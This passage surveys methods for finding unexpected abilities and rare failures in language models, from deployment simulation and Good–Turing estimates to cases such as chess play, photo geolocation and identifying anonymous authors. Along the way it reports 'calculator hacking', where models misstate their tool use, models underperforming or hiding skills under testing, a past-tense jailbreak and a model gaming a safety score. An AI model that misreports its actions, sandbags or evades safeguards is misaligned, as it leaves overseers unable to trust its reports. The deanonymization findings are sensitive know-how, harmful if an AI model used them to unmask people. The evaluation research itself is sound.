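With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents each. As the subject, GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. People recruited online judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers largely agreed with the automatic scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic scoring was slightly too generous, and it was less reliable on the tasks that people found hardest, where a surprising ability would matter most.

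About a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from finished. The results also depended on which model did the searching. When Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they found 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including more unusual ones such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. Since the subject was the same, most of the difference came from the questions. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists and using the method alongside existing safety tests.

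Piper's discovery would have been hard to make with this method. A scientist model might well propose asking who wrote a passage, but a fair test would need an unpublished passage by a known writer. The scientist model could not invent one, and the subject model might have memorized a published one. The experiments also used only text and a single exchange, so they would miss abilities that depend on tools or a long conversation.

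Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), at the Vector Institute in Toronto, made the idea more systematic in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*. Their scientist model divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as factoring expressions, and wrote 8,529 problems. Testing everything is expensive, so they also developed a way to choose what to test next. Software places the capabilities on a map, with similar ones close together, and tests a few. It then estimates the other scores and how uncertain each estimate is, and tests the capability whose result would reduce the uncertainty most.

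This saves money if a model that is good at one skill is also good at similar ones. Afkanpour and colleagues assume that scores change smoothly across the map, which is reasonable for most of school mathematics. But an isolated jump in ability breaks the assumption, and people often mean such a jump when they speak of a surprise. The software can also choose only among capabilities that the scientist has already named, so it is less suited to finding new ones.

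### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tried to borrow some of the variety of public use before the public gets the model. In July 2026 it published a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers real messages that people sent to an earlier one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

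1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Staff settle on a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new. The share of replies that a grader model marks as misbehaviour becomes the forecast for the released model.
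5. If OpenAI releases the model, staff apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is unusual, and it is valuable because it lets a developer find out how wrong its tests were. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. For the earlier models, they worked backwards from known results.

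The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. For categories of forbidden content, it got the direction right 92% of the time when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which covered only forbidden content and use prompts that had previously caused trouble, were right 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance. Across all categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

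Predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecast that merely repeated the previous model's rates would probably correlate well too. Williams and colleagues ran a tougher test by comparing their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that rates would stay the same. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the categories a developer most needs to know about, but nobody can tell beforehand which they will be.

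The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main difference.

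Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step 3. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught it before that model's release. This result covers only one fairly common problem, in hindsight, so it does not show how often the audit would catch rarer ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

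Models may underperform when they can tell they are being tested. Replayed conversations reduce this problem because they look like ordinary use. Conversations are harder to replay when the model works with files and websites, since researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a second model imitated the tools' responses. Once this second model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, a third model could no longer distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

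Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this exercise with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An independent auditor could use WildChat to compare several companies' models, which no company's private records allow.

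However, deployment simulation measures propensities, and its success at that doesn't carry over to capabilities. The graders look for bad behaviour, which doesn't necessarily include correctly naming the author of a text. Even if a user had once pasted in an anonymous column and asked who wrote it, the grader usually couldn't check the answer. A developer could adapt the method by selecting requests that the old model failed and checking whether the new one succeeds, which might reveal some jumps in ability between versions.

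Testing on past conversations would still cover only what earlier users had asked. People learn what a model is bad at and stop asking for it, so the records may contain few examples of the tasks where a new model would surprise them. The sample for the main study also left out business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. If a new model comes with a new tool, earlier conversations can't show how people will use it.

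### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that current tests do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release. It describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and in the real world.

Many tests don't measure what they're meant to. A model can often use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice question, which makes its score too high. Testing whether a model can help with weapons is also difficult, because a thorough test might require the model to do some of the dangerous work.

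Even a sound test may not predict what happens in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Trials with real users could catch more of these errors. Ziosi and colleagues found that such trials rarely involve representative numbers of people, and that companies often neglect to measure how much a model improves what a person can do, even in hacking.

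Better tests and larger trials should narrow those parts of the gap. Bengio and colleagues are less hopeful about uses that nobody has thought of, because models can be used in so many ways that it is very difficult to design tests for every way they could fail. They give the example of researchers who found that simply putting a harmful request in the past tense was sometimes enough to get past a safeguard.

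## Whether the undiscovered remainder can be estimated

A list of capabilities need not be complete if its compilers can estimate how much it leaves out. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed in a forest, and drug companies estimate how common a side effect could be if it never appeared in a trial. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to language models.

### When nothing happens in *n* tests

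Suppose a tester asks a model for something dangerous *n* times and it refuses every time. Let *p* be the true rate at which it complies. If the tests are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would give this result a chance below 5%, so the highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* tests with no occurrence, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

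After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on a problem's rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the problem would occur 300,000 times in a billion conversations. A developer that replayed 100,000 old conversations without seeing the problem could not rule out a rate of 3 in 100,000. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would require three billion clean tests.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. Drug-safety staff use the rule for side effects first reported after a drug goes on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make such effects look more common than they are.

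A clean record is especially weak evidence about very rare harms. A model that causes harm once in a million requests will pass 10,000 tests 99% of the time, and a harmless model will always pass them, so passing barely distinguishes the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that below a certain rate of harm, no number of clean tests within a developer's budget is informative evidence of safety. The rate also depends on what the grader counts as harm. A stricter grader that flags borderline answers will count more cases, which may make the rate high enough to measure.

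Estimates for agents that work through many steps need further assumptions. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a clean record puts an upper limit on the risk from a long series of actions only if the tester also has a model of each failure's consequences, such as how much work the agent has to repeat.

### Types that have appeared only once

The rule of three works for a behaviour that somebody has already named. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating how often something of a new type will turn up. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to their codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good wrote it up in 1953.

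Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, use an urn of coloured balls to explain the problem. Someone draws *n* balls, putting each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will be a new colour. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of colours that have appeared exactly once.

If we pick one of the *n* draws at random, its colour is missing from the other *n* − 1 when that colour appeared exactly once. The chance of picking such a draw is *f*₁/*n*. This estimates how often a draw shows a new colour after *n* − 1 others, and one more draw makes little difference.

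Suppose a tester samples 1,000 tasks from a model's users and sorts them into types, 120 of which appear exactly once. The estimate is 120/1,000, so about 12% of further tasks will be of a type not in the sample. An error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a margin of about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 28%. With 100,000 tasks, the margin would be less than 2 points. The bound holds for every possible mix of tasks, and the error will usually be smaller.

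The 12% is a share of tasks and is a very poor guide to the number of missing types. There could be 10,000 missing types that each make up 0.0012% of use, or ten million that are each a thousand times rarer. A sample of 1,000 would look almost the same in both cases. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the model can do any of these tasks.

The answer depends heavily on how finely the tester sorts the data. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 recordings from wearable sensors into 14 types by activity. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of types with few examples rose as the sorting became finer, although the recordings were the same. With even finer sorting, about 95% of use fell into types with fewer than five examples.

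People can ask for the same thing in many ways, which makes this problem worse. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases separately inflates the number of types seen once. A developer could therefore make its coverage look better by sorting tasks into broad types such as "writing" and "reasoning", so an outsider would need to see the sorting rules to judge the result.

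### How many theorems a model can name

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Good–Turing to estimate how much knowledge nine language models contain that has not yet appeared in their answers. The researchers asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times to name 50 human diseases. Software checked the answers against sources such as Wikipedia and a medical database, merged different names for the same thing, and counted how many items had appeared once, twice and so on.

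They then estimated how many new items would appear if they collected 100 times as many answers. For *t* times as many answers, the basic formula is

*t* *n*₁ − *t*² *n*₂ + *t*³ *n*₃ − …

where *n*₁ is the number of items seen once, *n*₂ the number seen twice, and so on. When *t* is 100, the formula multiplies *n*₃ by a million, so a small accident in the sample can change the result enormously. The smoothed version gives later terms much less weight and stops after six to ten of them.

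The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Diseases named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

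The estimates changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of its answers were rare. Li and colleagues say that models typically express 20–50% of their knowledge. Across all their experiments, which also covered finding medical literature and inventing jobs, the share ranged from about 10% to 100%.

The estimate that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters has learned over six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet is hard to believe. Claude probably kept repeating the same famous ones. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and settings that allow more varied answers raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total. The method therefore seems to estimate how many theorems a model would eventually output in response to a particular prompt, which may be far fewer than it has learned.

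Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were very close, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the rest. The test is therefore good evidence for modest extrapolation, but much weaker evidence for the hundredfold extrapolation used to estimate the totals in the table.

Using a theorem also takes much more than naming it. Li and colleagues would like to count proof techniques too, but they say software can't easily identify which techniques a proof uses.

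### Forecasts from near misses

The rule of three treats all clean tests alike, even though some come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take this difference into account in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour being tested for.

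These chances add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the few most effective prompts often carry much of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how effective the best prompt will be:

1. They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. They convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities.
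3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Under fairly general conditions, these points should lie close to a straight line.
4. They extend the line to the number of prompts they expect after release.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how well the most effective of 90,000 would work, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

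Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues let the model write full answers and checked them for a telling keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

A year later, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the method did badly. Using real user prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

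Such errors can occur when the test set happens to lack a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example where a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line through its scores described only the ordinary prompts.

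Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this training cut the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60, and on the toxic prompts a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3. The idea is promising for dangers that developers can already score. But Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, so developers should also check it with measurements they did not use in training.

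Other researchers deliberately search for rare failures while tracking how rare they are. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts with random prompts, keeps the ones that produce the worst answers, looks for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, prompts that survive three rounds represent about one in a thousand of the original population. With as few as 200 tests, it could estimate how often a model writes extremely long answers.

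The random prompts are strings of words that a program generates, and the estimated rates varied considerably with the program. Eshra and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but should not be used to estimate how often a failure will occur in real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids choosing a population of prompts by estimating the risk from one prompt at a time. To work out the total risk, a developer would still need to know how often people send each prompt.

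### Predicting success from general abilities

A forecast of a rare failure covers only one behaviour. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict whether a model will succeed at tasks that nobody has given it before. They rate each task on 18 scales, mostly from 0 to 5. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two measure how unusual and how long the task is.

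A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers ran 15 language models on them. They trained a simple program to predict each model's success from the ratings, and compared it with two programs that used the question text instead. The table shows how well each program separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

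| What the program predicted | From the 18 scales and guessability | From a fine-tuned language model | From word averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The scales helped most on the least familiar questions, where a developer most needs a forecast. But for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, a much larger drop than for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models.

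Microsoft's article *ADeLe*, which covers the version published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed. In the earlier version, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time.

A newer method predicts how a model will do on hard problems from the way it solves easy ones. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions by different models. These comparisons predicted the models' ability on harder problems with about a fifth of the error of a forecast that assumed models would only match the previous half-year's average. But forecasts of this kind are least reliable when ability jumps. The method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025 when the researchers used the models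 of late 2024 as a guide.

### What the estimates assume

All these methods require the tests to resemble what people will do with the model. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same population, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and people find new uses. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts only from the mildest attacks in the password game, the squared error of the original forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two populations of prompts can be almost identical overall and still differ greatly in their most dangerous cases. The assumption is probably safest when forecasting how people will use the same chatbot next month.

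The methods also work only if someone has already named what to look for. Jones and colleagues need a way to recognise the harmful answer. Li and colleagues count a theorem or disease only if it appears in a reference source. The scales of Zhou and colleagues are more flexible, because a tester can rate a task that nobody has tried, but someone still has to propose the task. None of the 18 scales measures how well a model recognises a writer's style, and the researchers say the scales don't yet cover images or robotics.

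Finally, a skill has to appear when the tester asks for it. The password-locked models described earlier could fail 10,000 tests in a row, and the rule of three would correctly give a very low success rate for prompts without the password, but that rate would greatly understate what the models can do. More tests also help less if a model recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour throughout. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that single change limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

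### Skills that nobody has requested

Even if all three assumptions held, the estimates would apply only to the population of tasks that the tester sampled. Suppose a tester draws a million tasks from a large collection that contains no request to identify an author. Almost every type of task in the collection will have appeared many times, and the Good–Turing estimate will approach zero, even though the model may be able to identify Kelsey Piper from 125 words of her writing.

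Sampling from real users is better, but the sample may still miss a rare request, such as asking who wrote an anonymous text. The estimated share of unseen requests would include it, along with obscure recipes and questions about rare insects, but the tester could not learn from the estimate that one of them revealed a worrying skill. If no user had yet thought to ask, the request would not be in the population being sampled.

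In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit. When tasks recur, a tester can check the most common ones, and the worst-case error in describing a model's behaviour shrinks with the share of use left unchecked. If no task ever recurs, no finite number of tests reduces the worst-case error. Real use lies between these extremes, and similar tasks often need similar skills, so testers can usually do better than the worst case.

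The estimate also depends on the source of the tasks. In Lu, Hu and Clune's experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 generated many more kinds of task for GPT-4o than GPT-4o generated for itself. A Good–Turing estimate based on GPT-4o's tasks would have predicted how many more new kinds GPT-4o would generate, but not how many Claude might add. A tester who stops seeing new kinds of task should therefore try a different source before concluding that little is left to find.

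## Capabilities that users found after release

Since 2020, users have found several abilities that AI developers had not advertised. Researchers and bloggers later measured some of them, so readers can compare the first excited reports with the measurements.

### Step-by-step reasoning and chess

The oldest well-known example is the instruction to "think step by step", which let language models solve mathematics problems they had previously failed. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and its paper introducing the model did not describe this way of prompting. Some users had probably found it before researchers made it widely known in early 2022. By then OpenAI had trained newer versions of GPT-3, which may account for some of the improvement.

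On Monday, 18 September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for writing ordinary English text. By that Friday, people online had found that it played chess at roughly the level of a skilled human, and Carlini (2023) described the discovery that day in *Playing chess with large language models*. Carlini gave the model the moves so far in standard notation and asked it to continue the text. It beat him, and it made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. GPT-4, supposedly the better model, could not finish a game against him without making several illegal moves.

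The model solved some very hard chess puzzles but failed some trivial ones. Carlini also took positions from real games and found legal but very unlikely moves that led to the same positions. The change in moves would not affect an ordinary chess program, but the model was only about half as good at solving the positions when they were reached this way. It may have imitated weak players because the strange moves resembled theirs, or it may have lost track of the board.

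Nothing in OpenAI's description of the model indicated that it could play chess well. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company as saying that the model had "similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models". It also reports that a year later the blogger Dynomight found that most language models still played terribly. GPT-4o, however, played almost as well as the older model if the prompt included three examples and told it to repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next. By then GPT-4o had been available for about six months, and its users had mostly seen it play badly.

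In December 2023, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. If it trained GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on similar games, which seems likely, then someone at the company had deliberately selected good chess games for that model's training. An outsider with a list of the training data would have had a reason to try playing chess against the model.

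### Locating photographs

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that can crop and enlarge parts of an image while it reasons. The next afternoon, BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) reported that users were finding they could upload a photo and learn where it was taken. Kelsey Piper made the ability famous later that month by posting that o3 had named the exact Californian beach in one of her pictures. BGR's article contradicts Goedecke's claim, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, that nobody had noticed the ability in the two weeks before Piper's post.

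The ability also existed before o3. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* cites a finding by the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4o, an earlier model, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not.

OpenAI had known even longer that its models could work out where a photo was taken. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests of the company's first widely available image-reading model on public collections of photos. OpenAI found that the model could usually place a picture no more precisely than the city, and warned that this skill could reveal the location of people who wanted to keep it private. More than a thousand outside testers had used the model before its release, and a fifth of the prompts in a sample were general requests about an image, including what place it showed.

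OpenAI (2025) released o3 with a system card that covered whether the model would refuse to identify people in photos but did not mention working out where a photo was taken. heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* found no explicit mention of the skill in the company's announcement of the new image features either. Yet one of OpenAI's own launch demonstrations depended on it. According to BGR, the company gave o3 a photo taken through a window and asked which films had been made there, so the model first had to work out the location.

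o3's ability is therefore a poor example of one that surprised its developer. OpenAI had tested an earlier model for the ability, published the result and demonstrated the improved version, but it left the ability out of the document where a worried reader would have looked.

### How accurate o3 was

A year later, Goedecke tested how much o3's accuracy depended on the prompt. He collected 200 images, mostly ordinary outdoor scenes, from Wikimedia Commons and two other public sites. He asked o3 where each was taken, once with a plain prompt and once with the long prompt Piper had developed, which many people believed had unlocked the ability. He then tried two newer OpenAI models with the plain prompt.

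| Model and prompt | Median error | Images within 25 km | Images within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 83.2 km | 58 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| o3, Piper's long prompt | 102.3 km | 59 of 200 | 99 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163.3 km | 26 of 200 | 74 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 156.5 km | 39 of 200 | 77 of 200 |

The two results for o3 are close enough that the long prompt may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Piper built the prompt by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided the error, then adding the answer. Goedecke points out that models readily produce made-up explanations like these and tend to confirm that any change was an improvement. His whole test cost about $15 and took six hours, and he admits he did not think of running it in 2025 either.

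The newer models were considerably worse, so a skill found in one version may not carry over to the next. Goedecke did not try other prompts on them, so they may be capable of more than his results show. His images were public, and some could have been in the models' training data. He doubts that this mattered much, because a model that had memorised them would have scored higher.

Depending on the photo, the model can be more dangerous than a typical error of 83 km suggests. In the month of o3's release, *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested the model on 50 photos of people in revealing surroundings, and it came within a mile in 60% of cases. Street layouts and front yard designs were the most useful clues, and accuracy fell significantly when the researchers covered up such details. Neither this result nor Goedecke's average could have been predicted from the other, so a single entry for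 "geolocation" in a system card would need to specify the kind of photo.

Early in 2026, most of a year after the first articles about this ability, Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* still described most people as unaware that widely available AI tools could work out where their personal photos were taken.

### Recognising authors

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and Piper posted her discovery the next day. She found the ability so quickly because one of the tests she runs on each new model is to paste in an unpublished draft and ask who wrote it.

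Opus 4.7 was probably not the only model that could sometimes identify Piper from her writing, although she called the ability specific to it. In her own tests, ChatGPT was less reliable than Claude and failed on the column about foreign television, but it also named her as the author of her film review and her college application essay.

Other people began repeating the test immediately. One of Piper's readers first got the same wrong names that Piper had got from ChatGPT and Gemini, then realised that Claude was taking them from a list of favourite writers in the reader's account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Stevens, the self-described minor internet personality, used two paragraphs he had written on 17 April about a wrestling move. He thinks perhaps three throwaway comments online connect him with the sport. Claude responded that it did not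 know who he was, but it reliably produced his name. It did not do so when he gave it the same introduction without the two paragraphs.

Claude also failed to identify some writers. It mistook a friend of Piper's for Piper herself, and its other guess was a member of the same private chat channel. Mills, who has written online under his own name for more than ten years, reports in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Claude could not identify him from the full text of a blog post he had already published, even though he had accidentally left in the title. Claude also could not identify one of his readers, who has published hundreds of pages of technical writing, from travel pieces, even after the reader told it which academic field to search.

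Mills suggests that the model recognises the style of a small community and then names its best-known writer, which would make its successes less impressive. If so, Claude would identify Piper's writing correctly but also credit her with the work of everyone who writes a bit like her, and Piper could not discover this by testing only her own work. This explanation fits the case of the friend whose message Claude attributed to Piper well, but it does not fit the case of Stevens, who is not a famous representative of any such community.

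It is still unclear whether Anthropic had mentioned the ability anywhere, but outside researchers were already studying it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which appeared in February, two months before Piper's post, studied models that could search the web and choose from a pool of candidates. Piper showed that a user could paste in a paragraph and ask who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates.

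### A test on unpublished peer reviews

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) followed these anecdotes with a large test, published that December as *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Most of their data came from anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference and had ethical approval to analyse 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers.

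The researchers gave each model one text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access, no list of candidates and no other writing samples. They also tried texts that people posted online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The table shows the percentage of authors that four of the models named correctly.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
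|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| Other unpublished reviews, six writers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 |
| New research papers (any co-author) | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 |
| New short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| New Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| New signed peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

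The ICML figures allow for small differences in a name, such as a missing middle initial. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2%. AI probably wrote about half of the signed reviews, and excluding those raised Fable 5.2's score on signed reviews to 39.3%.

Desai and colleagues did not test Opus 4.7, the model Piper used, so their study cannot confirm how good it was. But the study shows that the ability she had found in one model was common among leading models by the end of the year.

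#### Who is at risk

The study also tested something close to Mills's theory. The researchers gave the models only a person's name and asked them to rate from 0 to 3 how well they knew that person. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, its success rate rose from 2% for users with no recent activity in that part of the site to 69% for users with more than 500 posts and comments there in a year. It identified who wrote 4% of the stories by authors without a profile on Goodreads, a site for rating books, and every story by an author with more than 10,000 ratings.

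People who have published a lot are therefore easier to identify, but the number of publications can be a poor predictor. Among the ICML reviewers, the number of papers a person had written had a correlation of only 0.13 with how often Fable 5.2 recognised their reviews. The correlation was higher, at 0.31, for how often the person's name appeared near the name of a major machine-learning conference in a large collection of web text. Recognition seems to depend on how much of a person's writing the model was trained on and still retains, which the person has no way to look up.

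Mills was right that people with almost no public writing are fairly safe from identification for now. But he expected fame to determine who could be identified, and few of the 3,342 reviewers can be famous outside their field. More people are also becoming identifiable. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2's success rate at identifying Reddit users who were only slightly familiar to it rose from 8% to 38%, and it began to identify a few it had rated as unfamiliar.

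#### Style, subject and confidence

The models can identify a writer from what the writer knows as well as from style, so a person who wants to stay anonymous has to disguise both. In a test on 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 was given five keywords for each paper and asked to name two researchers who work on that problem. One of the two was an actual author 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when the model saw the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to name the author, it was right 76% of the time. Among reviewers who signed their reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of those who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

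Having an AI model rewrite a text gives some protection. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts in a less recognisable style, the success rate of Opus 5.5 and Argon on the 398 unpublished reviews fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 17% to 10%.

ICML publishes the names of most of its reviewers. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 that list, it identified who wrote 76% of a sample of 2,000 anonymous reviews, up from 55% without the list. It could have identified at most 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

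The models' confidence also helps show which answers are right, which matters more to a real attacker than average accuracy. For every 100 public texts, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in about 25 of its answers, and about 22 of those (87%) were correct. Only about 5 of the other 75 were correct, so an attacker could ignore that group. Wrong answers with at least 80% confidence made up 0.3% of all answers. If the model had been naming the best-known writer in each community, it would have made many more of these mistakes.

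Fable 5.2 refused or failed to answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, but for only 14 when they used the API. A tester who used only Claude Code would have underestimated how easily other people could get an answer. Claude Code can also make a model seem more capable than it is. In an early run, it quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text by the same person, so the researchers ran nearly all of their tests through APIs.

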